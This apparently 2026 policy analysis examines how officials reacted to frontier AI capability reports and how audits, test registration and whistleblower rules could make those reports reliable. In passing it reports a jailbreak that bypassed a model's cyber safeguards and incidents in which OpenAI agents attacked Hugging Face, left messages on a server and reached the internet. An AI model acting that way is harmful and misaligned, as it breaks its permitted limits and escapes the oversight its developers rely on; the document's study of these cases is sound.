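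The US government first restricted an Anthropic release two months later. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos technology with safeguards meant to prevent cyberattacks. It had told the government several times about the planned release, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

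Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was meanwhile testing the model. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards and obtain information useful for a cyberattack, and promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to have a call scheduled with the administration. According to Axios, Amazon shared its report on the jailbreak with officials on Thursday 11 June.

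The government acted the next day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. to stop all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

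The decisive new evidence was therefore Amazon's private warning to officials, between Tuesday and Friday, that the safeguards could fail. Officials had known about the model's claimed hacking skills since April and had let the release go ahead. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter contained no specific details of the concern. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said it had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check, so the public still can't judge how serious the failure was.

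The public report may still have affected the decision. A jailbreak is only as dangerous as the abilities it unlocks, and Anthropic had repeatedly described those abilities as too dangerous for general release. The same jailbreak would probably have drawn less attention in a model without that reputation. This is an inference, since there is no public record of the officials' reasoning.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The short suspension is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the problem was minor, but also with a serious problem that the company fixed.

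### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks after the Fable order. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the model's capabilities to the US government before the launch and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government approved access customer by customer, which went further than the voluntary reviews in an executive order of 2 June.

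Officials made the request before OpenAI published the system card, so they cannot have based it on the published version. TechSpot (2026) reports that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had raised concerns. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

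OpenAI publicly rated Sol below the "Critical" level because the model found bugs and some building blocks of attacks in two browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that its thresholds could not capture every way to misuse the model. Officials were more cautious than the rating alone required, either because they used a different standard or because they had seen more than OpenAI published.

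OpenAI accepted the preview but did not want this process to become the long-term default. It argued that the restriction kept good tools from people who defend computer systems. Mosk's results for Mythos Preview give that argument some support, since the defenders with access found many more flaws. The customer approvals also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which Sol joined from inside one of OpenAI's own tests.

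### The European Union's questionnaires

The European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by 26 August 2026, less than four weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Borak links the requests to hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) also makes this link and says such requests can precede a formal investigation.

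The incidents may have made the Commission act more urgently, but they probably don't fully explain its questionnaires. A regulator with new powers would likely have sent them anyway. The Commission wrote to dozens of companies, most with no publicly known incident, and it also asked about copyright, which is unrelated to hacking.

Private information helped determine who received a request. Virkkunen said that the European Commission left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The AI Office had been receiving information from developers since August 2025, according to a Commission guide to the rules. The Commission confirmed talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but would not say whether they were among the recipients, according to *More than 30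 AI companies were covered* (2026). The companies whose models caused the most concern may therefore have received no formal request.

| Official response | Role of public reports | Role of private evidence | Role of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about Mythos Preview, April | Probably prompted them | AISI's own tests in Britain; unclear in the United States | None known |
| Suspension of Fable 5, June | Made the hacking skills widely known | Amazon's jailbreak report prompted the order | None known |
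| Restricted preview of Sol, June | None for the system card, which came out later | OpenAI showed officials the capabilities beforehand | None known |
| EU information requests, August | Unclear | Earlier private talks spared some companies a request | Hacking incidents preceded the requests |

California's lawsuit against OpenAI likewise followed an incident. Officials in these four cases did not impose any restriction because of an alarming figure in a published report. Four cases are too few to support a general rule, and a public report can influence a decision without being mentioned in it. But what officials have heard privately is probably a better guide to a government's next restriction than what the reports say.

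### When a strong response improves conduct

A strong reaction to published results can make companies behave better. The standard example is the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998. Inspectors already scored restaurants, but customers rarely saw the scores. Under the new rules, restaurants displayed a letter grade in the window, and an A required at least 90 points out of 100.

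Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Restaurants with an A for hygiene earned about 5.7% more, while those with a C earned about 1% less. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

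The study also found that unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90 or just above after the grades appeared, which suggests that inspectors were rounding borderline cases up to the threshold. The health benefit may not have been real. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that a record salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the grades, and that illness then fell by a similar amount in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Their objection undermines the 20% figure but has little effect on the evidence about customers and inspection scores.

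Even the stronger part of the result depends on conditions that AI reports lack. Outside inspectors graded every restaurant with the same checklist, and customers saw the grades when choosing where to eat. AI developers grade their own models with tests they selected, and most customers have no reason to care how a model answers questions about pathogens.

Cardiac surgery shows how a strong response to public reports can go wrong. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the number of deaths after heart bypass surgery for each hospital and surgeon. Surgeons could improve their figures by operating better or by refusing the patients most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying in surgery and 20 with a 10% risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 die. If the surgeon refuses ten of the high-risk patients, the expected death rate among the remaining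 90 falls to 2.0%. But if those ten have a 20% risk of dying without surgery, expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 2.8 to 3.8.

The published figures adjusted for how ill patients were, but a surgeon could see risks that the formula missed. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) therefore compared all elderly heart-attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania, whether or not they had surgery, with those in other states. After publication began, hospitals in the two states shifted bypass surgery toward healthier patients. Publication helped match very ill patients with suitable hospitals, but on balance spending rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest, at least in the short run.

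AI developers choose which models to release. If customers and officials punish every alarming report, a developer may release the models that test well and keep its most capable ones inside the company for longer, where California requires no public report. Its published record would then improve while its more dangerous models stayed out of public view. The attack on Hugging Face, carried out mostly by an unreleased prototype, shows that a model can be dangerous before it is released.

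### What candour costs the developer

A developer that reports a danger honestly may face a restriction that a vaguer rival avoids. Suppose a restriction on a dangerous model would cost its developer $200 million, and the chance of one is 60% if the developer describes the danger clearly but 20% if it is vague. The expected cost is $120 million for a clear report and $40 million for a vague one, so the developer can expect to save $80 million by being vague in its next report.

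Officials can change this in two ways. They can penalize developers for failing to report dangers that officials then discover. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least $400 million, because officials discover only 20% of such cases. Or they can respond more mildly to developers that report a danger themselves. If an honest developer faced only a limited preview that cost $50 million, its expected cost would fall to $30 million, and reporting honestly would cost less than being vague, even without a penalty.

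| Treatment of a dangerous model | Expected cost of a clear report | Expected cost of a vague report |
|---|---|---|
| Same $200 million restriction for everyone | $120 million | $40 million |
| Extra $400 million penalty for a concealed danger | $120 million | $120 million |
| A $50 million preview for developers that report clearly | $30 million | $40 million |

The Fable order was closest to the first row. Anthropic had been open about the model's hacking ability, and the government still chose a restriction so broad that the company switched the model off for everyone. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the same standard would essentially halt all new model releases if officials applied it across the industry. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if testers can find a narrow jailbreak in nearly every model, officials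 have to decide which jailbreaks matter. A developer could reasonably expect them to start with the models whose own reports sound most alarming.

The lack of an explanation strengthened the incentive to report less. A developer that knows which finding led to a restriction can fix that problem, but one that receives only an order may write less about everything. It may also let fewer outsiders test its models, since an outsider's private report led to the Fable order within a day. Officials would then trust the published reports less and rely more on what they hear privately, so the public would learn less.

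Companies can also benefit from being candid about dangerous capabilities, which adds to the temptation to exaggerate them. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview drew the attention of central bankers and helped present the model as the best available for finding flaws. Mosk's results suggest that Anthropic's claim about finding flaws was largely justified, but a less careful company could issue a similar warning about a less capable model.

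OpenAI's statements on Astra are some evidence that the events of June did not stop developers from reporting dangers. Within three months of the Fable order and the Sol preview, OpenAI publicly gave Astra its highest danger rating for cybersecurity. But it probably could not have hidden Astra's abilities if it briefed officials before the launch, as it had for Sol. A better test will be whether a developer reports a danger that only it knows about, though outsiders may not find out if it doesn't.

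## What would make mandated reports more reliable?

The best evidence, from factories in India, supports audits by people the company neither chooses nor pays. Rules requiring such audits, combined with repeat checks, cut false reports of compliance there by about 80%. No AI developer appears to work under such rules yet. Several cheaper rules would fix particular faults in AI reports, but they can't establish whether a developer's tests were any good.

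### Standards, registered tests and lists of changes

A minimum reporting standard would require developers to state test conditions that are otherwise missing, such as the token budget, the number of attempts and the human baseline. Developers could already meet much of such a standard, since the best practices from three 2025 reports, taken together, at least partly met 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria. Developers need to know these details to run the test, so the extra work is mostly writing them down. A developer could still comply without informing anyone by writing "appropriate elicitation" in the relevant field, so the standard should require numbers wherever possible.

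Who writes the standard also matters. OpenAI has promised to work with other developers on voluntary, industry-led standards. A panel of four experts advised California's governor in November 2026 to have the state set the baseline instead, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers know more about testing than officials do, but they have a reason to leave out whatever they do badly.

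Advance registration would deal with selective reporting. Before testing a model, the developer would file a list of the tests it planned to run, their budgets and the results it would consider alarming. Suppose a test misses half of all dangerous models. If a developer runs five independent versions of the test and publishes only a clean result, the share of dangerous models that can get a clean report is

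1 − 0.5^5 = 97%

If the developer has to name one version in advance and report its result, the share falls back to 50%.

There is some evidence from medicine that registration makes reports more reliable. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when a public registry opened, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only 2 of the 25 later trials. Other research practices were changing too, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

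A developer could cheat by testing privately first and then registering the tests that went well. The state could make this harder by requiring registration before the final version of the model exists, although testing earlier checkpoints would still give the developer a good idea of the results. The state could keep the list of registered tests sealed until the model's release so that rivals and attackers don't see it. Registration could also give developers more reason to avoid tests that might produce worrying results, though less so if they could send exploratory results to officials in confidence.

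A duty to list every framework change would take almost no effort to meet, because software can compare two versions of a document in seconds. Anthropic already publishes such comparisons for some of its revisions. A developer could still frustrate readers by rewriting the whole document, so that nearly every line appears as a change, or by moving a commitment into another document. Such a move is a real possibility now that OpenAI and Anthropic each have a statutory framework and a separate safety policy. A better duty would cover all of a company's safety policies and require the company to state where each old commitment is now and whether it has become stricter or looser.

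### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution on three visits a year and report to the state regulator. The system had many formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for inaccurate reports.

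Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test different auditing rules. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new rules for two years. Under these rules, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

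The researchers also ran repeat checks on some factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

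A reader of these audits wants to know how far to trust a reading that shows compliance. The study's estimates give a rough answer, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation:

chance that a reported pass is false = (reported passes − true passes) ÷ reported passes

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit according to repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
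| Readings within the limit according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Chance that a reported pass is false | 34% | 8% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

The factories under the new rules also polluted less. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

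The study can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins business, even with some repeat checks. If nobody repeats the readings, a factory can bribe whichever auditor it gets. If the fee doesn't cover the work, auditors will skip it. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which is weaker, non-experimental evidence that the bonus helped by itself.

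The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the checkers began colluding with the auditors.

### Who chooses and pays an AI developer's auditor?

AI evaluators mostly work for the companies they evaluate, as Gujarat's auditors did before the experiment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote one of the state's new auditor laws, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that evaluators were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous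 OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). METR had admitted to a similar worry while drafting its report on the Hugging Face attack.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory | Factory |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, by lot | Central fund | Not the factory |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal | Presumably the developer, on standard terms | Presumably the developer, until a better model exists | Presumably the developer; an oversight body could end accreditation |
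| Illinois, from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer, but the fee can't depend on the findings | Presumably the developer |
| California's 2026 auditor laws | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| California panel's proposal | Possibly the state | Developer | The state could revoke a licence |
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | Developer, unless it agrees otherwise | No rule | Developer, unless it agrees otherwise |

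Illinois bans auditors' fees that depend on the findings, which removes the most direct incentive to please a client. But a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, so auditors can still profit from a reputation for leniency.

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws seem to regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one, despite the article's headline. They also regulate much the same things as the certification and qualification rules that failed in Gujarat. A registry can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does little to reduce a competent auditor's fear of losing a client.

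The panel's November recommendations go further and would require auditors to hold a state licence, which they could lose by failing to stay independent. The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers. The panel wants a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, which suggests that developers would still pay them directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, prefers a common fund paid for by companies and governments, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. Such a fund, combined with assignment by the state, would come close to the Gujarat rules. The legislature would have to approve the panel's recommendations before any of them took effect.

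*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal for what an auditor should do. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking only those the developer prefers, and they would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Their findings would come with conditions and would lapse if those conditions no longer held, for example because further training had changed the model. This would deal with reports going out of date, which a better-written system card can't do.

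They also define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the developer provides. The second, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to private information and less trust in the company's statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the developer. A determined developer could therefore still mislead even a good auditor today.

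To keep auditors independent, the proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but don't choose one in their main recommendations. Several of the writers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and such organisations would gain work if audits became compulsory. This is a reason to give more weight to the Gujarat results than to auditors' own case for auditing, though it doesn't undermine that case.

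Waiting periods could cause problems in such a small field. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the November review of California's law by Singer and colleagues, one of its writers has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Strict rules would prevent some conflicts of interest but would also exclude some of the few people who know how to do the work.

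### Can anyone repeat the checks?

Gujarat's repeat checks worked because two people can measure the same chimney with the same equipment. For AI, a second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same checkpoint. Scores vary by chance, so a single mismatch would prove little. But if the auditor was unbiased, each rerun would be about as likely to score higher than the auditor's result as lower, and at least nine of ten would score higher only about 1% of the time. The state could judge auditors on such patterns, much as Gujarat based its bonus on an average over several pollutants.

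This would work for automated tests but less well for verdicts that depend on expert opinion, such as Anthropic's "below CB-2", because two panels of virologists can disagree in good faith about whether a model has original ideas. The state could still ask a second panel to rate the same transcripts without knowing the first panel's answer, which would at least show how much the verdict depends on who was asked.

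Assigning auditors at random is also harder when few organisations can do the work and each knows only some of the hazards. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An AI auditor might stay with a developer for two or three years, as long as the developer can't end the assignment or choose the next auditor.

### Evaluators inside the company

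An evaluator working inside a company can see things an annual auditor would miss, such as an abandoned test or a warning that staff dismissed. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. Both commitments are voluntary, so their value will depend on terms each company can set for itself.

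The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the closest thing to a test of basing evaluators permanently at an AI developer. More time and access improved the findings, but OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine and publish. A permanent evaluator would have more time but would also need to be free of such limits.

Working closely with a company may also make an evaluator less critical. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But in their own study, the same audit firms became more truthful when the incentives changed.

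More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to let evaluators keep full editorial control. They also suggested giving several groups the same access as a developer's own safety staff. A developer then could not end all scrutiny by dismissing one group. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work, which would also make lenient groups easier to notice.

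### What a developer can safely leave out

Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, because a full account of a biological test might teach someone how to make a weapon. But readers can usually judge a test without seeing its most dangerous details.

| Information | Help to an attacker | What the developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, attempts, token budget and human baseline | Usually small, though it shows which model to choose and what an attack might cost | The figures |
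| Correct instructions for making a pathogen | Potentially large | How many steps the model got right, and how experts rated their importance |
| Prompts that get around the safeguards | Large until the developer fixes the weakness | How long the testers needed and what kind of help they obtained |
| Unfixed software flaws | Large until users install a fix | The number and severity of the flaws, with details later |

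Deciding what to publish will sometimes be difficult. A breakdown of scores by pathogen would help a specialist judge the danger, but it might also show an attacker where the model is most useful. The developer could publish the total score and give the breakdown only to officials. It should still publish the verdict, the strength of the test and the fact that it ran the test, because without them readers could not tell a safe model from a badly tested one.

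An independent auditor or official could read the full and redacted versions of a report and say publicly whether the developer had a permitted reason for every removal and whether the missing material would make a reader more worried. METR did something similar when it vouched for OpenAI's removals from its report on the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

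An auditor who checks only the redactions would miss any bad result the developer left out of the original document. The auditor should also compare the report with the registered tests and the company's computing records. Unregistered tests use computing power, so they leave traces in those records unless the developer runs them under another name.

California could also require developers to file the complete documents with the state. At present, officials may see the missing material only after a dispute begins. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the panel wants auditors to give regulators their unredacted findings. This would let officials check a public summary soon after its release.

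Confidential filing has its own weaknesses. The state would need staff who understand the documents, and a single breach could expose the secrets of every large developer. A company might bury an alarming result in thousands of pages, or move awkward material from the public version to the private one. As in the European Union today, outsiders would have to trust officials to read the documents carefully and speak up if a summary is misleading.

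### Whistleblowers and penalties

Audits may still miss a result that a few employees agreed not to record. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce its law. The Midas Project's role in the first year supports this argument.

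Under SB 53, whistleblowing employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them, but only the Attorney General can sue over a bad report, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The panel would extend the whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. That should help the people who attack models to find their weaknesses, many of whom work on contract. It would cost the state little, but a developer could respond by letting fewer people see sensitive results. No study appears to have measured how much whistleblower protection improves AI reports.

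Heavier penalties are most useful when offences are likely to be detected. In the earlier example, deterring a developer with a 10% chance of being caught took a $55 million penalty. If audits raised that chance to 50%, $11 million would be enough. Better detection can therefore replace much of the penalty, but California's $1 million maximum would still be too low.

A large fine for breaking vague promises could make reports worse, because a developer can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less. The state would do better to combine heavier penalties with a fixed list of facts that developers must report, and to reserve the largest penalties for deliberate concealment. A developer that promptly reports its own mistake should pay much less than one that waits for an auditor to find it.

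### OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. A month earlier, it had identified its own agents as the attackers of Hugging Face, but the attack had not triggered any of the law's disclosure rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, which the company supported only after the governor signed it.

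Under OpenAI's proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen their own security so that models can't get around internal controls.

This would fill a gap, since release reports miss dangers that arise before release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who often criticises OpenAI, welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that an unreleased model can be dangerous. But the quoted wording covers monitoring and doesn't mention publishing the findings. It also defines serious incidents by the threat to outsiders, so the warning signs in May and June, when agents left messages on OpenAI's own server and reached the internet, might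 not have met the definition. And the proposal wouldn't make system cards more informative about a model's abilities.

The panel's plan would do more for outsiders. It would extend disclosure rules to cases where a developer loses control of a model, such as the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). It would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. A shorter deadline gives officials earlier warning but leads to more errors in first reports, so developers should be able to correct a report without penalty.

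Singer and colleagues likewise want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They add that officials have to decide how to triage that information, a choice that matters more as the number of reports grows. An office that receives hundreds of reports about agents opening blocked websites could easily overlook a report of a serious incident.

### Cost, incumbents and box-ticking

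Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected that the cost of the stricter rules OpenAI requested could create a regulatory "moat" protecting established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had argued in 2025 that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

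The objection is weaker while the heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, but it could still matter for companies just above that threshold. If an audit cost $2 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it on the audit, while a company with $40 billion would spend only 0.005%. A common fund that companies paid into in proportion to their revenue could solve both this problem and the conflict of interest.

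For the largest developers, delay is likely to cost more than the audit. METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access in its Hugging Face investigation, which is about five minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. Delaying a new model by one day could cost that company millions. Auditors could avoid some of the delay by working alongside the developer during training, though a very short deadline would bring back the problem of weak elicitation.

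The more serious worry is that audits become a routine that satisfies the law but finds nothing. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, says that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports both views. Audits there were compulsory throughout, but they produced mostly paperwork until a reform made them far more accurate. The reform gave auditors a reason to do the work by paying enough to cover it, checking their results and preventing factories from replacing them.

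Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. The 2002 reform still let companies hire and pay their own auditors. In February 2026, SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. If they adopt only the panel's licences and not its suggestion that the state assign auditors, AI developers will also be able to hire and pay their own auditors.
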